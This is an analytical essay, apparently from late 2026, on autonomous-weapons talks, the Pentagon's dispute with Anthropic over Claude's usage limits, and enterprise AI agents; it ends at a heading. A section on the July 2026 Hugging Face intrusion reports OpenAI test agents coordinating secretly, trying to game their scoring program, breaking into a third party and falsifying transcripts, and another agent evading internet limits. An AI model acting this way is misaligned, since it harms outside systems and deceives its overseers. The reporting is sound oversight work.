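Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, which reproduces an AFP report, describes a draft that would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol". The protocol would mostly have set out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, with further rules to follow where appropriate. A diplomat told AFP that the conference was very close to agreeing to negotiate something and that only one delegation was actively opposed. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "Nobody's innocent" and thought other countries were hiding behind Russia.

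The conference ended shortly before five on Saturday morning. Its members told the expert group "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028. The group will also recommend whether that instrument should be binding, according to Anews. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had sought a text everyone could accept.

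The previous review conference closed on 17 December 2021, ten weeks before the invasion. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported that governments had agreed only to keep talking. In 2023 the CCW's members told the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument", and in 2026 they told it to work out the instrument. They have therefore formally moved forward during the war, but voluntary guidelines would satisfy the new mandate, and any one of the 128 parties can still stop the work in 2028.

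Officials and campaigners who had pushed for a treaty judged the result differently. Izumi Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had just voted in New York for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk. According to the Greek site Infocom, a diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

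Whether Nakamitsu's optimism is justified depends on what the expert group does next. The group has moved more slowly than its supporters hoped at every stage. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in Geneva that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, and the landmine ban shows this is possible when the countries most opposed to a ban do not take part in the negotiations.

### Ukraine's position

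Ukraine has more experience of drone warfare than any country except Russia, so its view would carry weight. According to LB.ua and others, the Guardian reported that Ukraine was among the states that either supported a new protocol or were open to one, which are quite different positions. The same group included China and Iran, which had both abstained in New York three weeks earlier, so being open to a protocol may commit a government to very little.

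A two-tier protocol would restrict Ukraine little at present, because most of its drones would remain legal. Ukraine would mainly lose the freedom to drop its own rule that a person decides on each attack. If Ukraine relaxes that rule and still supports binding limits, that will be stronger evidence that a country can use drones heavily and support a ban than anything Ukraine said in November 2026.

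### What the public accepts

Public opinion has a small place in the laws of war. The Martens clause, which dates from 1899, refers to the "public conscience" where no specific rule applies, and campaigners cite it against autonomous weapons. They therefore have an interest in evidence that people reject these weapons, and for years opinion polls seemed to provide it.

The American political scientist Michael Horowitz doubted that such polls meant much, because they asked about the weapons without any context. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) reports two survey experiments in which he gave Americans different scenarios and compared their answers. Respondents were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they worried that other countries or armed groups would do so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American soldiers.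 Both conditions now hold in Ukraine, where each army faces an enemy with the same technology and is short of troops. If Ukrainians and their neighbours react as Horowitz's respondents did, the war should have weakened public opposition.

A more recent survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), can partly check this. In January 2026, the researchers questioned 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Each respondent rated six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. Within each set, the AI either advised a person, acted with a person involved in the decision, or acted alone.

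Support was consistently higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as the AI took over more of the decision. People in all nine countries accepted fully autonomous killing least. A ban limited to weapons that choose human targets would therefore prohibit the use the public accepts least, and governments could adopt it without asking voters to give up military AI in general.

The other results are less encouraging for campaigners. Moral opposition to killing by machines mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal weapons, though Jungherr and colleagues had expected it to lower support for military AI across the board. The best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was beneficial in ordinary life, followed by hawkish views on the use of force. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their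 country must not fall behind. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia supported military AI more. This is roughly what one would expect from Horowitz's experiment, but people who distrust Russia may differ from others in many ways, and a single survey cannot show whether the war changed their minds.

The survey also can't show a trend, because Jungherr and colleagues asked their questions only once, almost four years into the full-scale war. Horowitz's experiments can't serve as a baseline, since they covered only Americans and used different questions. Public support for autonomous killing might have doubled since 2021 or not changed at all. The survey does show that people still clearly dislike the weapons in countries whose news has been full of drones for years.

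### Whether the war closed the window

The argument that drone use reduced support for a ban starts with governments' fear of the enemy. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* quotes Ruben Brekelmans, then Dutch defence minister, describing the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side would be better off if both held back but neither dares to do so alone. Before 2022 the danger was hypothetical for most European governments. It is now easy to picture, because Russian drones hit Ukrainian towns every day and Russia is the country most determined to block a treaty.

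The war in Ukraine also gives moderates a reason to settle for less. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard argues that governments should abandon a "ban or bust" mentality because autonomous weapons are already causing casualties in Ukraine every day. He reports that some policymakers see value even in political declarations or guidance on existing law, while others fear that modest steps would rule out stronger ones later. His claim about Ukraine goes well beyond the evidence, since people still choose the targets of most drones there. But if enough officials believe it, they will see a preemptive ban as pointless, whether or not the weapons are in regular use.

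The opposing argument is that the talks had stalled before drones were used on a mass scale. Russia and the United States blocked negotiations in 2018 and again in 2021. In December 2021, after reports that Azerbaijan and Israel had used autonomous weapons, Clare Conboy of Stop Killer Robots said that technology was "beginning to outpace the rate of diplomatic talks" (Fortune, 2021). Campaigners were already thinking of leaving the CCW for a separate process like the one that produced the landmine ban. Nearly five years later, no group of states has started one.

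It is harder to blame Russia and the United States for that delay, because neither could veto a treaty negotiated elsewhere. Kmentt attributes it to Western governments that want rules but fear that a treaty without the major powers might restrict their own armies and not their rivals'. He finds this shortsighted, because the draft rules would ban only weapons that armies could not use lawfully, and he doubts that a weapon beyond human control offers much military advantage. He argues that a government that waits for Russia is accepting that both sides may use weapons it believes to be illegal.

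His argument is strong against the worst weapons, such as a drone that attacks anything warm. It is weaker against a drone that loses its radio link and then chooses between two armoured vehicles on an empty road. That drone might well be lawful and would certainly be useful. Governments near Russia are thinking of this second kind, and the war has probably affected how they see it.

The major powers opposed a treaty before the drone war began, and their opposition is enough to explain the deadlock in the CCW. The war may better explain why the states that want a treaty have not gone ahead without them, but the evidence is thin because those states were already hesitating before 2022. If fear of Russia is now the main reason they hesitate, the effect should appear first among Russia's neighbours, five of which gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty.

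## The US military's use of AI models and its dispute with Anthropic

Ukraine set its own rule that a person decides on each attack, whereas in the United States a supplier, Anthropic, tried to hold the government to a similar limit. In early 2026, the company refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The military already relied on Claude for planning, and reportedly used it against Iran within hours of banning the company. The dispute therefore tests whether a supplier can maintain its limits once a customer depends on its product.

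### How Claude entered military planning

Claude is Anthropic's large language model, software trained on vast amounts of text that can summarise documents, answer questions and write code. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had a special version, Claude Gov, available through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

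One of those platforms is the Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and helps staff find targets. It grew out of a Pentagon project, begun in 2017, to sort drone footage with software. After employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for the project, and the Pentagon continued with other companies.

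According to CIGI, which draws on the Wall Street Journal and Axios, Claude's tasks within Maven included assessing intelligence, planning strikes and simulating battles. A model can condense reports that an analyst would otherwise read one by one, or simulate an enemy's possible responses to a plan. As far as is publicly known, people still decided whether to attack, so this work did not make any weapon autonomous. For a long time, the Pentagon allowed only Anthropic's models on its classified networks, so it had no ready substitute there.

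Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyze foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these terms technically and could not see what the military typed into the model.

### The January 2026 memo

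On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the Pentagon. He ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". CIGI also quotes an instruction to keep "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the use of AI. Under the strategy, AI agents would be used in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

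Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* warns that the memo "apparently removed" a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase comes from a Pentagon directive that dates from 2012, and leaving it out of the memo does not necessarily cancel the requirement.

Anthropic's two limits mattered most where governments had not set any, because "any lawful use" permits a great deal where the law is silent. The laws of war apply to every weapon, but no American statute or treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, and the UN talks have not changed that. Surveillance law has similar gaps. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, notes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing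 without a warrant. He thinks such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

### From the contract talks to the ban

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From 4 December Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

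On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic executives. By the executives' undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called their concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and called the two threats contradictory, because the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

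On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, but required the company to keep serving his department for up to six months. Congress had created the power to make such designations in 2010 to keep hostile suppliers from sabotaging military systems. According to Amodei, no government had ever applied the designation to an American company.

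Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael, whose memorandum had described Anthropic as an unacceptable security threat, emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States was already bombing Iran by then. CIGI repeats reports in the Wall Street Journal and Axios that American forces relied on Claude, through Maven, within hours of the announcement on 27 February. These press accounts do not show what Claude contributed to any particular strike, but Anthropic's own conduct is consistent with them. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with engineers' support, so that troops would not lose important tools during "major combat operations". In late March, The Week's *Judge sides with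 Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited the Washington Post's report that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in the bombing campaign.

This use broke neither side's rules. Hegseth had allowed six months for the change, and Anthropic had no objection to Claude helping with intelligence and planning. The company had earlier faced a complaint that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

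Neither of Anthropic's red lines covered mistakes that people make with AI's help. On 28 February an American strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* cites Bloomberg's finding that outdated images, flawed intelligence and overreliance on AI contributed, and that some military staff had trusted Maven too much when selecting targets. Palantir replied that no evidence showed its software was at fault, and nobody has shown that Claude was involved. If Bloomberg is right, those staff trusted an automated system too much, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

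### Replacing Claude

On the day of the ban, the Pentagon also reached an agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Human Rights Watch, OpenAI accepted "any lawful use". OpenAI said it had kept a safeguard. CIGI quotes OpenAI's head of national security policy, who argued that providing the company's models only through the cloud would keep them out of weapons, sensors and other military hardware, because an autonomous weapon has to run its AI model on board.

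Unlike Anthropic's limit, which concerned what the military does with the model, OpenAI's concerns where the model runs. OpenAI's limit would exclude a drone like Russia's V2U but seems weaker against other arrangements. A model in a distant data centre could still choose targets and pass them to a missile battery, unless the contract or the law required a person to approve each one. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had agreed to "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone. The executive in charge of OpenAI's robotics team resigned in protest within days.

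The Pentagon was still removing Claude from its systems six months after banning it. On 5 March its chief information officer gave departments 180 days to stop using Claude, a deadline that fell at the start of September. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the move was nearly complete. A court order had kept part of the ban suspended since March, so the delay is not a reliable measure of how much the Pentagon depended on Claude.

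On 20 November CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon still used Claude. In an interview reposted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he answered, "Not for sort of war activities," which leaves room for other uses. The government has also kept working with Anthropic elsewhere. Press reports in April said the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a model good at finding weaknesses in software.

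### Two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations separately on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation and the wider ban on 26 March. Lin (2026) said the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could switch to another supplier. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon's technology chief considered the ban still in force. In Washington, the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military supplies during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

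The final rulings also reached opposite results, largely because the two laws differ. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law covers risks from suppliers that mean harm, whereas the appeals court held that the second law does not require a harmful motive. The court did not dispute that Anthropic had none.

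| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, designation unlawful | 25 September 2026, designation upheld by two votes to one |

The second ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude and stop its contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling lets the government punish American companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply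 Risk Ban*, 2026). On 18 November the administration opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

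### Who decides what is allowed

The Pentagon's main argument is that a private company should not decide how an elected government fights within the law. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical military technology keeping control over lawful uses of it. Michael has said that Anthropic told the Pentagon in December 2025 to phone for permission whenever it wanted an exception to a red line. A commander in the middle of an operation would have good reason to reject such an arrangement.

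This argument would have justified choosing another supplier, which Lin held the Pentagon was free to do, but she ruled against the wider punishment. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the military has installed it. The government did not rebut this evidence and dropped Michael's claim. Michael also described Anthropic's terms more broadly than the court record does. In November he complained that Anthropic forbade using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development, but Lin found that by the end of the talks it insisted on only two limits.

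The judges in Washington put more weight on a remaining worry that Anthropic might train a future model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considers lawful. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas called that fear reasonable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao described the model as "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

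Anthropic's argument relies on the same unpredictability. Amodei wrote that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that using them this way would put troops and civilians at risk. If nobody can be sure what a model will do, an army has reason to worry about refusals, but a stronger reason not to let the model choose whom to kill. Both arguments rest on the opacity of AI models in general, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

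Later evidence, including errors by Anthropic's own model, supports the company's judgement about reliability. IBTimes UK describes tests in which Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, showed several models satellite photographs of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. By then a wall had separated the school from the neighbouring military compound for years. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model tested, and in 72% when the researchers said the pictures came from a video game. The researchers sometimes asked for exactly three targets, which may have pushed the models to mark more buildings. Refusals were rare. Anthropic said the requests broke its rules, which its model had not reliably followed, and that it was adding safeguards.

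Amodei's refusal on weapons was also conditional. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help the Pentagon make AI more reliable for them. His refusal was therefore weaker than a strict red line, and, as with Ukraine's rule, better software could remove the reason for it. He did object in principle to mass surveillance of Americans, which he called incompatible with democratic values.

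Critics of the Pentagon worry most about the incentive for other companies. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University whom CIGI quotes, argued that the Pentagon was offering very profitable contracts to the first company willing to cross an ethical line, which "starts a race to the bottom". OpenAI's agreement on the day of the ban fits his description, as does xAI's decision to supply its Grok model. But OpenAI did attach some conditions to its models, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic. Anthropic could also afford to refuse, while a smaller company might have given in. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report, says the company claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most any company has raised this way.

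### Summits and Chinese purchases

Barnes expected the same race between countries. Governments have discussed voluntary rules for military AI at the REAIM summits on its responsible use, which began in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the 2024 document in Seoul. In February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries endorsed the next one in Spain. The United States, China, Russia and Israel were among those that did not.

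The later document was meant to turn general ideas into practice, which gave governments more reason to hesitate. Even so, the fall in endorsements is hard to reconcile with the steady support for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. Like those resolutions, the summit texts are not binding, but they cover all military AI, including the planning and intelligence software that many armies now use. Governments may find it easier to support a treaty on weapons they do not have than a code of conduct for software they already use. The American refusal probably had more to do with Trump's return, since the US had endorsed the 2024 text while its forces were already starting to use Claude.

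After the summit in Spain, Michael Horowitz, whose survey experiments had cast doubt on polls about autonomous weapons, warned that talks stress risks and limits while armed forces hurry to adopt AI. He feared that UN negotiations in particular could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". The dispute with Anthropic partly supports him. Diplomats in Geneva had argued for years over the definition of an autonomous weapon, while the Pentagon and Anthropic fought in 2026 over a clause in a usage policy that no treaty mentions. But the clause covered the same subject as the Geneva talks, so the talks were slow more than irrelevant.

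China's plans are harder to see from outside. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed thousands of the Chinese military's procurement requests since 2022. According to CIGI, they found it prototyping AI to pilot uncrewed combat vehicles, detect cyberattacks, track ships, and identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. The researchers suggest that China's leadership wants these systems partly because it distrusts its own officers. More than half of the most senior officers have lost their posts since Xi Jinping began his campaign against corruption in the armed forces. If the researchers are right, China wants autonomy partly for political reasons, which a treaty on battlefield behaviour would hardly affect.

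The Chinese military's purchase requests are weaker evidence that a weapon is in use than wreckage from the front. They show what the military wants, and a prototype may never reach ordinary units. For the Pentagon, the requests still strengthen the case against limits, because planners tend to prepare for what a rival may soon have.

### What dependence did to the red line

The Pentagon depended on Claude for uses that Anthropic allowed. No public evidence shows that it used Claude for either forbidden purpose, and Amodei wrote that, as far as he knew, the two exceptions had not held back the military's adoption of Anthropic's models. The dispute is therefore not evidence that a forbidden use cannot be stopped once it has begun. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for those purposes before it needed to, partly because Claude had become so important that any condition on its use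 looked like a risk.

For a few weeks that importance also gave Anthropic some bargaining power. Hegseth considered forcing it to supply Claude, and Michael was still negotiating after the bombing of Iran had begun. But the Pentagon depended on a kind of software that other companies could also provide. Once those companies had access to classified networks, Anthropic's refusal restricted only its own work with the Pentagon.

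Anthropic kept its red line under threat of losing much of its business with the government and its contractors. The red line still failed to limit the military, because the military had other suppliers. Landmine exporters followed the American example in the 1990s, but demand was already weak, and many of the sellers were responding to the same public horror at mines. The market for military AI, by contrast, is growing, and other companies stepped in to supply the military.

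The removal of Claude also counts against the strong form of the claim. If Vincent's report and Michael's answer are accurate, the Pentagon removed a deeply embedded system from its war planning in well under a year, much of it during a war. It could do this because it had substitutes, and removing every AI model would be far harder. But a ban on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would not require that, since the Pentagon could keep its software for summaries and planning.

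## AI agents in companies and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The Pentagon could drop Claude because other companies sold similar models. A business that uses AI agents can change suppliers too, but a ban on agents, or on some of what they do, would apply to every supplier. The cost of a ban would depend on how much work companies have already handed over to agents, and nearly all the figures on that are self-reported.

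### How far companies have adopted agents

The most quoted figures come from the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey of businesses about AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June, asking whether their organisations were "scaling" agents, a stage beyond experiments and pilots. The US Census Bureau asks firms a simpler question about AI of any kind, and *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports the results. Anthropic has published figures on its own use of Claude, including in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

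| What the figure measures | Latest | Earlier | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling agents | 40% | 27% a year before | People answering McKinsey |
| Smaller organisations that are scaling agents | 22% | 22% a year before | People answering McKinsey |
| Organisations where AI of any kind has added to earnings | 37% | About the same a year before | People answering McKinsey |
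| US firms using AI of any kind | 22% | 18% eight months before | Firms answering the Census Bureau |
| Anthropic's new code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Low single digits before February 2025 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Under 1% in February 2026 | Anthropic |

All six figures are self-reported, though the Census Bureau has no commercial interest in the results. McKinsey advises companies on AI, and the people it surveys seem to expect more from the technology than it delivers. In 2025, 32% of them predicted that AI would shrink their workforce within a year, about twice the share who now report that it did. Anthropic can count lines of code, but it used its own models to judge whether Claude "led" a piece of research.

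The 40% figure is also weak evidence of how much work agents do, because a large organisation counts if a single department is scaling them. Within any one business function, such as IT or human resources, only 3% to 12% of McKinsey's respondents reported scaling agents. The survey closed on 8 June, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion, so it cannot show whether the incident discouraged companies from using agents.

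### Whether companies depend on them

Armies in Ukraine would lose battles without drones, but few companies depend on agents that much. About 80% of McKinsey's respondents said AI made them personally more productive, but the share who saw any effect on their organisation's earnings has not changed in a year. About a fifth said that running costs had limited their use.

Agents also still fail in ways that make them risky to rely on. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish while running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. An earlier trial in Anthropic's own offices had gone much better, so performance in one place was a poor guide to performance in another.

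One McKinsey finding does suggest that companies are becoming dependent on agents. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. If such a company lost its agents, it would keep the software but might have neither a supplier nor enough programmers to maintain it. That would make a general ban on agents expensive within a few years.

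Hardly anyone is asking for a general ban on agents, though. The proposed red lines for agents are narrower and cover, for instance, cyberattacks that AI carries out by itself and AI that improves itself without human control. A retailer or an insurer would lose nothing under a rule against agents breaking into other people's computers. The rule would be harder to apply to security firms, because an agent that tests a client's defences does much the same work as one that attacks a stranger. The difference is whether the target gave permission, which is easier to check than the difference between two kinds of drone software because the client can confirm it.

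AI developers depend on agents much more than their customers do. If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, a rule that kept agents out of AI research would take away a tool its staff use all day, and would need the cooperation of companies competing to use agents more. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed had needed human intervention. A rule requiring such supervision would still fit current practice at OpenAI, but will fit it less well each year if the trend at Anthropic continues.

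### What happened in July

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that intruders had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two employees and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, to OpenAI for six days. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they took no payment. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Six days is a short time to examine an attack of this size.

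OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, describes in a post how the agents worked for days between 7 and 13 July on ways to get the test's scoring program to accept cheating.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported OpenAI's initial explanation that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR later concluded that they had mainly been trying to find out how the scoring worked. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face because it held something that might help them get a good score. A rule against building AI to attack third parties would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not asked for the attack.

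According to noze, the investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined, which recorded what agents had written and done, were falsified. Such falsification would be a problem for future inspectors because a treaty or law on the conduct of agents would depend on these records, much as a rule on autonomous weapons depends on knowing whether a pilot was in control.

The incident was large but not unique. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had reported similar cases and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

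The evidence came from trials, as it did with the laser rifles of 1995, and none of it involved agents in ordinary commercial use. This suggests that governments can see what is wrong with a technology before it spreads. But the harm was to computer systems, and it produced nothing like the photographs of maimed civilians that helped the campaign against landmines.

### The companies' response

In July METR asked developers to log every such incident and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the developers' own inquiries. OpenAI partly met this request in August when it decided to admit the team.

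The first pauses came in August. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models close to release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers and restricted access to its most dangerous functions. It was the first model the company had rated "Critical" on its own scale for hacking ability.

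On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal, the only one it could carry out alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

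A similar but smaller incident followed on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access during training. The company announced a broader pause covering training, testing and the use of software tools by its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also cancelled the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

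These decisions delayed OpenAI and probably cost it a good deal of money, so they are better evidence of restraint than a signature. However, a company would show the same restraint without any red line, since it can't sell a model that may attack third parties. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to OpenAI.

### The White House accord

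On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and says the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

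More than two months later the accord was still voluntary but had acquired dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports what officials and the companies settled on 3 December:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place.
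- It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January date.

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. No signed document has come closer to a rule against such intrusions. The companies promised to watch for this behaviour, but the White House statement mentions no penalty if they fail to stop it.

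### The dialogue with China

Four days before the accord, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They also agreed on a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the name the White House prefers. It was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

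Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). At the time, American delegates in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

The agreement is vaguer than the headlines about it suggest. Bessent described it in a television interview, and according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), the White House did not respond to a request for more detail. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI and that neither side announced a major breakthrough. The promise is also limited to major military actions. A drone that picks out and kills one soldier is hardly a major action, so both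 governments could keep the promise while fielding the weapons campaigners want to ban. In 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement sounds broader, but it is too loosely worded for anyone to check whether it is being kept.

### Congress and the states

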